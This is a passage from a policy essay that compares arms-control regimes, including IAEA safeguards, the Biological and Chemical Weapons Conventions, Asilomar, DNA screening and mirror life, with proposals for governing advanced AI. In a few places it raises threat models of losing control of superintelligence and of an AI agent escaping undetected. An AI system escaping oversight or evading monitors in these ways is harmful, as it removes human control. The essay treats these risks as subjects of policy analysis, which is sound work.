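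Inspectors can't punish the violations they find. The IAEA's board of 35 governments can report the offender to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure, and they are the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons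 left on their territory. North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT, left it and tested a bomb.

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) called the IAEA's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s. It also credited the agency with helping to reverse the violations it found, except in North Korea. The paper was published two years before the attacks on Iran, and the record in the hardest cases since Iraq is more mixed.

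**North Korea.** In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its declaration. Negotiators later persuaded it to freeze its plutonium plants, but the deal collapsed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea allowed inspectors only limited access, after long negotiations, and later evicted them (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the case a "failure" (AFP, *UN nuclear chief warns Iran must not become 'failure' like N. Korea*, 2023). Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, object that this verdict overlooks the inspectors' success in detecting the problem. Detection did give other governments fourteen years' warning before the test, but they didn't prevent it.

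**Iraq after 1991.** Inspectors dismantled what was left of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and early in 2003 they reported no sign that Iraq had revived it. The United States invaded on 20 March anyway, and its own search later confirmed the inspectors' finding. Even accurate inspections can fail to restrain a powerful state that has decided not to believe them.

Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Intelligence services had found the reactor before the inspectors did. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action because Russia and China were opposed.

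**Iran.** Iranian dissidents exposed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors reached it in February 2003. Sanctions and years of talks led to a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% and gave inspectors wide access. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

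The IAEA board found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the attack on 22 June 2025. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian printing of a November 2026 report, describes what the agency did next. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A September deal to restart inspections lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it over.

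After a second war, which began in February 2026, the board referred Iran to the Security Council that September, for the first time in 20 years. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency says it can't conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the attacks prevented inspectors from visiting it the next day as planned, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it has left inspectors knowing much less about the material Iran would need to build one.

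### The states that kept their weapons

The treaty has done least about the arsenals of the five states it allows to have nuclear weapons. Several times, only luck or one person's judgement may have prevented disaster. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine captain reportedly prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Inspections of nuclear material in civil plants could not have prevented any of these incidents.

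Agreements between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Together with the end of the Cold War, they helped cut the world's stock from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. Most of those agreements are no longer in force. The United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*). New START expired in February 2026.

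Three months later the NPT's members met for four weeks to review the treaty and, for the third time in a row, failed to agree on a joint final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The main dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on the sentence (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

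That may be too gloomy, because a failed conference doesn't change any member's obligations. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that all three meetings broke down over a single regional issue, which such conferences should not make their focus. But negotiators failed to agree even after dropping any mention of North Korea's programme and the call for a successor to New START. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the members still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

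### How much of this is the treaty's doing

Nobody knows how many states would have built nuclear weapons without the NPT, so the difference between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned there might be and the actual nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. Many of its members never wanted a bomb. Sweden had largely decided against building one before it signed, so it shouldn't be counted as a success for the treaty.

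Alliances explain much of why more states have not built nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built them, but the United States promised to defend them. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret programmes in the 1970s, American pressure did more than inspectors to stop them. Nuclear weapons are also expensive and difficult to build. Libya spent decades trying to get a bomb and never came close, even with Khan's help. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the taboo against doing so makes the weapons less attractive to a government that wants something it can use. McNamara thinks the NPT helped strengthen this taboo.

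In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members, adjusting for the fact that states with little interest in the bomb were more likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment could only use what researchers can measure, so governments' private intentions may still explain some of the difference. But the result makes it hard to argue that the treaty did nothing.

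The treaty and the other causes also reinforced each other. American pressure on South Korea was easier to justify once South Korea had signed the treaty. Inspections let a government see that its neighbours weren't building a bomb, which gave it less reason to build its own. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with suspicious nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and later joined the NPT.

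An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one would not produce the same results. The United States could offer South Korea protection in place of a bomb, but advanced AI also promises wealth, and no ally can easily offer a substitute for that. Enriching uranium is still difficult after eighty years, whereas the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly. There is also no taboo on using AI, as there is on using nuclear weapons, and most people would not want one.

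### What the record suggests for AI

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines what happened after inspectors reported a problem, whereas calls for such an agency usually focus on the inspectors themselves. In Iran, Security Council sanctions led to the 2015 agreement, which weakened after one American election. The other two cases involve the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for breaking the ban, but Russia protected Syria from stronger action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the agency did not open an official investigation.

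Wasil still wants such agreements. He thinks inspections provide information that governments can trust, and he doesn't expect compliance to last forever. An AI agreement might only need to last until researchers learn how to build advanced AI safely, which he suggests could take 10, 30 or 50 years. This is a more modest task than the NPT's, which has no end date. But nobody knows how long the research would take, and North Korea tested a bomb 21 years after joining the NPT.

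Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He favours an AI inspectorate and thinks it would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA largely had the equivalent of both, and hardly anyone disputed its main findings about Iran, but this didn't prevent war. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but they couldn't tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. Brundage expects the same problem with AI. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres without being able to tell whether a company had secretly switched off an important safety feature.

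Brundage also compares how much time governments would have to react. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. He thinks it possible, though far from certain, that a dangerous change in an AI system could take hours or even seconds. If so, the IAEA's one-month detection time for weapons-usable material would be useless as a model. Inspectors would need continuous automatic monitoring and an agreement in advance on how to respond to an alarm.

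Watson gave a harsher verdict in a 2023 article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. If those who fear AI are right and they rely on something like the IAEA, he wrote, "then we're already doomed". The nuclear record supports him if a single violator is enough to cause a catastrophe. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years because a state can own a bomb without using it. It might not survive one state or company that built a superintelligence and lost control of it. A system that stops all but one of the states that try to cheat, which is a success with nuclear weapons, could therefore fail completely with superintelligence.

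Watson's conclusion is too strong where the danger builds up over time and depends on how many people take risks. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, it would be about 39% over 50 years. Rules that only halved the yearly risk would lower the 50-year figure to about 22%, and few other policies could do as much good. Brundage similarly argues that even basic shared standards would ease some of the pressure on competitors, because each would know that the others weren't abandoning all caution.

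Partial measures can also lead to better ones. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, points out that the missile agreements of the 1970s prepared the way for treaties that shrank the American and Soviet arsenals, though the agreements themselves did not shrink them. The blogger Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson from 1946, that limited, targeted enforcement may be far easier to achieve than a world monopoly.

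This reply has two limits. Partial rules could make matters worse if governments trusted them too much and stopped looking for violations, as happened with Iraq before 1991. They also take time to build. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023) notes that even setting up the agency took years. The agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima, the NPT came into force 13 years after that, and the Additional Protocol followed 27 years later. For most of that period, the number of nuclear-armed states grew slowly enough for the rules to catch up.

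## How biological weapons are controlled, and how well that has worked

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because enriching uranium takes a large plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide. But a small team can grow bacteria in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Microbes copy themselves, and nobody can recall a contagious one once it is spreading. Knowledge of how to handle microbes spreads through papers and students, and most people who use it are trying to cure or prevent disease.

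Much of this is also true of AI, which is why some people think biological weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear ones. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on those that biology laboratories use. The comparison is weakest for small teams, which can copy and modify a model whose weights are public but still need a huge data centre to train a leading one. Biological weapons are also harder to make than people often assume. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease and apparently made nobody ill. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

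### A ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them.

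The negotiators banned microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. They couldn't just list forbidden microbes, because hospitals and vaccine makers need many of the same ones. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, everything relevant to the treaty is illegal unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The same bacterium can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The ban also covers microbes nobody has discovered yet, so it doesn't go out of date as a list would.

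The drawback is that someone has to judge what the owner intends. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without any dangerous microbe in it, to study the threat. American officials considered this defensive and therefore legal, but they probably would not have accepted the same explanation from Moscow.

Honest laboratories also vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose that one laboratory in a thousand is secretly making weapons, and that inspectors have a 90% chance of recognising it and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. For every thousand laboratories they inspected, they would suspect about 50 innocent ones, and fewer than 2% of the suspects would be guilty. Inspectors could investigate the suspects further, but that would cost money and expose honest laboratories' secrets.

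A similar rule for AI could cover someone who trains a model to design pathogens. It would not cover loss of control, because a developer that built a superintelligence nobody could stop would probably have meant it for peaceful use. The size of a model would also reveal less about its purpose than the size of an anthrax stock does. No vaccine maker needs tonnes of anthrax, so a large stock is evidence of a weapons programme, but almost any honest customer would find a bigger general-purpose AI model useful.

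### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that did some civilian drug work and used it as cover for developing biological weapons. The weapons programme, which also included the army's own sites, came to employ tens of thousands of people, and most of its growth came after the Soviet Union had promised not to have such a programme.

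In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading opponent of biological weapons, thought the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to Sverdlovsk. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

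Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union, a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, violated it on a huge scale for almost two decades, and the treaty itself imposed no penalty. The ban restrained only countries that intended to comply. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs.

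Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American specialists visited Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts gave innocent explanations for it. A later agreement on mutual visits broke down because Russia would not open its military laboratories. In recent years the United States has said that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programmes, and both countries deny it.

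Inspections might still have reduced the fear that helped drive the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He toured American sites in December 1991, found no weapons programme and soon left his job. In the second version of the race game above, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and Alibek's account suggests that some Soviet officials expected the United States not to.

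Insiders matter at least as much as inspectors in exposing secret weapons programs. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, and Iranian dissidents exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz before the IAEA reached it. An AI agreement could protect employees who report secret projects. This would cost little and require no new technology, though it would work less well in a country that punishes whistleblowers' families.

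### Why the treaty still has no inspectors

A country that suspects another of violating the Biological Weapons Convention can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. No country did so until 2022, when Russia alleged that the United States was running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the request failed. Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto an investigation of itself.

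Members also agreed in 1986 to exchange information each year, and the reports now cover laboratories, disease outbreaks, defence research and vaccine plants. The most countries to report in one year is 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. The treaty had 189 members by November 2026 (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), so about two-fifths sent nothing even in the record year. Israel has not signed the treaty, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it. The Unit is the nearest thing the treaty has to an agency, but it has four staff and mostly supports meetings.

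Governments came closest to adding inspectors in 2001, when six years of talks had produced a draft protocol that would have made members declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The invented example of the thousand laboratories gives their argument some support, but they offered no better inspections. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so one refusal stopped it. According to CBW Events, its work could have continued without that rule, as several delegates wanted.

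Members set up a new working group in 2022. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that when the group's August 2026 session ended, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text of their report. They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before a 2027 conference that would decide what to do with the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

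The percentage overstates how close the talks are to success. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that if the whole report fails, no country is bound by what it has accepted so far. It names Iran and Russia as the two countries that objected in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found progress on a scientific advisory body but deep disagreement over trade. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales.

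Even if the current working group succeeded completely, its report would not create inspectors, but would call for another working group, on compliance and verification. Delegates already disagree about that group's scope. The United States wants to concentrate on the bans, while many others want to check more of the treaty, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting could not adopt its programme of work. It dealt only with procedure because of a Russian position that, as CBW Events noted, no other speaker explicitly supported.

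President Trump offered a different solution in September 2025, telling the United Nations that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) writes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the Biological Weapons Convention "essentially functions as a gentleman's agreement", and urges its members to use the political opening instead of picking apart the details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software can't create inspections that members haven't agreed to, although it could help them collect and compare information. A program that flags suspicious laboratories would also produce false alarms, and a government would still have to let someone in to check.

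CBW Events nevertheless sees an underlying success, because biological weapons haven't spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. The treaty probably deserves some credit, since it gives governments a shared rule, and no government today openly claims a right to biological weapons. But these weapons act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the army that uses them, so most generals never wanted them much. Governments would be much more tempted to break an AI agreement that relied on trust than they have been to break this treaty.

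### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows what inspectors can add. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it bans materials according to their intended use, but it also lists the chemicals of most concern and requires members to declare their stocks and many of their factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations, inspects ordinary chemical plants and monitors the destruction of weapons. It can also carry out challenge inspections, which, according to Wasil, can start 12 hours after notice. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

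Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No comparable programme has verifiably destroyed every declared nuclear weapon, and the BWC has no system for counting biological ones. Inspectors could verify the destruction of chemical weapons partly because armies need chemicals in bulk, which makes them easier to count than microbes that an owner can regrow from a small sample.

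The inspectors did worse with countries that hid weapons or went on using them. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. The fall of President Assad in December 2024 did more to bring Syria's leftover weapons to light than years of inspections had. The new authorities began working with the inspectors. They destroyed 42 leftover munitions in August 2026, and OPCW members restored Syria's rights, which they had suspended in 2021, according to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

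Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. Britain says Russian agents used Novichok, a nerve agent, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. One British woman later died. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain also accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny twice and of using riot-control chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids. Russia denies breaking the convention. Britain noted allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan as well.

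Punishment is left mainly to individual governments. In October 2026 the European Union extended its legal basis for chemical weapons sanctions to 2031, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations pledge alignment with EU's extended chemical weapons sanctions* (2026). The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, also depends on governments to pay their dues. In November its head said that about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, had not arrived, and asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

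This record suggests that AI inspections would work best on things that are large and few. An AI inspectorate might be able to detect a training run in a giant data centre, much as inspectors can find an army's chemical stockpile, but miss a stolen copy of a model's weights, as they would the small amount of poison that an assassin carries. Missing the poison is tolerable because an assassin's dose kills very few people, but a single copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could be enough for a catastrophe.

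### Safety levels in laboratories

Day-to-day safety in biology depends mostly on measures other than treaties. Many laboratories use a system of four biosafety levels, chosen according to the microbe and the work. The levels range from handling harmless microbes on an open bench to handling deadly ones in sealed rooms, using closed cabinets or suits with their own air supply.

Anthropic borrowed this idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, which require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. This makes sense because the strictest precautions then apply only to the few most dangerous systems.

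Laboratory biosafety levels rest on decades of experience with known diseases. A biologist usually knows which level a microbe needs before working with it, whereas an AI developer has to train a model and test it to find out how dangerous it is. A laboratory also tries to keep the microbe inside, while an AI company makes money by giving millions of people access to its model. The company's safeguards therefore have to control what the model will do for those users, which is harder than keeping a microbe inside a laboratory.

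AI developers also write their own safety levels, decide which one a model has reached and can revise the scale. In biology, the main American manual on biosafety levels is advisory, but funders often require laboratories to follow it, and separate laws cover the most dangerous microbes. Scientists who want to run an experiment usually aren't the only ones who decide whether their laboratory is safe enough for it.

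Pathogens can escape from laboratories even when the rules are good. In 2004 researchers at China's national virus institute in Beijing caught SARS at work. One of them infected her mother, who died. Health officials traced and isolated the people who had been exposed, and the outbreak ended after nine cases. They could do this because SARS patients fall visibly ill and are most infectious after their symptoms begin, whereas an AI agent that escapes may give no visible signs.

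### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work before a law required it. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. These experiments might have created a harmful microbe by accident, and nobody knew how likely that was. As far as anyone could tell, researchers complied.

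About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as experiments proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar is therefore a good example of precaution that could change with the evidence.

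The voluntary pause on recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar meeting is a less encouraging precedent for restraint between companies or countries. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and a delay of some months did them little harm. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, was founded the year after the meeting. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was expanding Biopreparat, its biological weapons agency, and the pause did not slow that expansion.

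AI researchers tried something similar in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer is known to have paused in response. Berg's group were asking people like themselves to hold back, while many who signed the AI letter had no model to stop training. Companies that were training such models stood to lose customers and investors to any rival that carried on.

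### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers usually order the DNA they need from companies that make it to their design. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The largest group of companies that do this, founded in 2009, has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world market. Screening stops relatively few honest researchers and doesn't require laboratory inspections.

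Screening orders for synthetic DNA is voluntary in most countries. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the policy. Screening also has gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had sent them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus in an authorised test. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with the companies on a fix that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned proteins.

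The closest AI equivalent to screening DNA orders is a cloud company checking who rents large amounts of computing power. The company could refuse a customer on a sanctions list or report an unusually large order. But while software can compare the sequence in a DNA order with known threats, an order for computing time doesn't reveal what the finished model will be able to do. Screening also works only while customers need the supplier, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers don't need a cloud company.

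### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus might start a human pandemic, to help prevent one. An American advisory board first asked them to leave out some details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Critics said the experiments risked causing a pandemic.

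The US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review of such projects, but only a handful went through it in the following years. In May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension while officials wrote a stricter policy. These limits applied mainly to research the government funded, so privately funded laboratories faced far fewer of them.

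Training a more capable AI model resembles research that makes viruses more contagious in one important way, since the people studying the danger also create it. But the virologist chooses that trait, so a reviewer can ask beforehand whether the knowledge is worth the risk. AI developers usually train for general ability, and dangerous skills may come with it whether or not they want them. Officials can also stop much pathogen research by withholding public money, whereas most AI training is privately funded, so a government would need a law to stop it.

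The comparison fits tests of dangerous abilities much better. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deliberately made a system more hazardous in order to study it. Regulators could require an independent review before such tests and set a minimum standard for the sealed environment, borrowing most of the procedure from biology. This would affect only a small part of AI research and avoid many of the drawbacks of a general limit on training.

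### Mirror life, a ban sought in advance

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things mostly use one form of each. Their proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

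In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems and microbes' natural enemies recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to recognise or stop a mirror bacterium. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants. It could use fewer nutrients than natural bacteria can, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still survive. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the risk.

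*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists now want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. The Straits Times proposes global rules, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and limits on work aimed at creating a mirror organism. It would still allow mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs.

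The campaign against mirror life is the closest biological parallel to a ban on superintelligence. Neither mirror life nor superintelligence exists, the fear of each rests on theory, and nobody can safely test that fear by building one. The campaign shows that experts can take such a danger seriously and give up a goal of their own before anyone has died.

However, the world loses little by giving up mirror bacteria. No large industry depends on them, no army is known to want them, and chemists can make the useful molecules without making the organism. People who would ban superintelligence but keep today's AI tools hope to separate the useful from the dangerous in the same way. That boundary is much harder to draw in AI, because companies improve their products by making them more generally capable, and nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is too dangerous to build.

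## The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon

Many critics reject the comparison with weapons altogether because useful AI is hard to separate from dangerous AI. A bomb has one use, while the same AI model can write software, summarise medical records and draft letters. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) concludes that AI isn't a weapon, and that designing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical rules. The objection combines several arguments, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

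### What it would cost to limit AI

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so most countries lose fairly little from strict limits on nuclear technology. They would have lost far more from similar limits on electricity in 1900, and the critics think AI is closer to electricity. AI Frontiers adds that many things besides AI might help a country build terrible weapons, including more physics PhDs, which nobody regulates as weapons.

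The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to the industrial revolution in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He was responding to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued from the nuclear comparison that if a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had good reason to destroy the company. Patel replied that by this logic governments could have seized any factory they wanted during the industrial revolution. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular things that industry made possible, such as chemical weapons, and he wants them to treat AI the same way. Dean Ball had similarly argued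 in Hyperdimensional's *Here's What I Think We Should Do* that no set of laws can control an industrial revolution.

Patel's history supports him only in part. Governments didn't take over industry, but after armies had used chemical and nuclear weapons, governments eventually did more than forbid their use. Inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories and monitor civil enrichment plants. Where a single misuse could destroy a city, states controlled the materials and the factories and left most other industries alone. The question for AI is whether regulators can find something similarly narrow to control.

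### Where to draw the line

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI's peaceful uses can't be separated from its dangerous ones, because a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. By contrast, a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction.

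But nuclear fission releases the energy in both reactors and bombs, and, as Röhrlich argues, states had to negotiate where to draw the line between them. Some peaceful activities fall on the weapons side of that line, such as running research reactors on highly enriched uranium or, as France does, extracting plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel. Governments accepted burdens on a few peaceful uses to make bombs harder to build.

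Anthropic's chief executive proposes a comparable line for AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), would require independent tests of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. He thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules, but he would not write those rules yet. His company has an interest in this because large developers can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

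A rule that requires testing new models before release would sacrifice much less of AI's benefit than a general limit on AI. If the tests took two months, hospitals and programmers would keep using the previous model and would only have to wait two months for the new model's improvements.

The critics are still right that a threshold for AI would be worse than the nuclear one. Uranium enriched to 90% has few peaceful uses, so restricting it mostly leaves valuable uses alone. But the most capable AI model is usually also the most useful, so a threshold would burden the most valuable systems.

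AI Frontiers would rather copy bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That is surprising in an argument against strict regulation, because the FDA keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Amodei also mentions drugs and aircraft, so the disagreement is about what to license. AI Frontiers wants existing agencies to judge AI separately in medicine, banking and other fields, while Amodei wants someone to judge the model itself before it reaches any of those fields.

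### Strategic value that rises by degrees

According to AI Frontiers, a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude bomb changes how other governments treat it. AI is more like aircraft carriers or engines, where quality matters more than simply having one. If so, non-proliferation has no obvious goal for AI, because inspectors can report that a country hasn't built a bomb, but there is no similar point at which a country "gets" AI.

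The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and the country needed many more years to develop missiles that might carry a warhead to the United States. An agreement can also be easier to keep when value increases gradually, because a state that cheats to get a slightly better model gains only a slight advantage.

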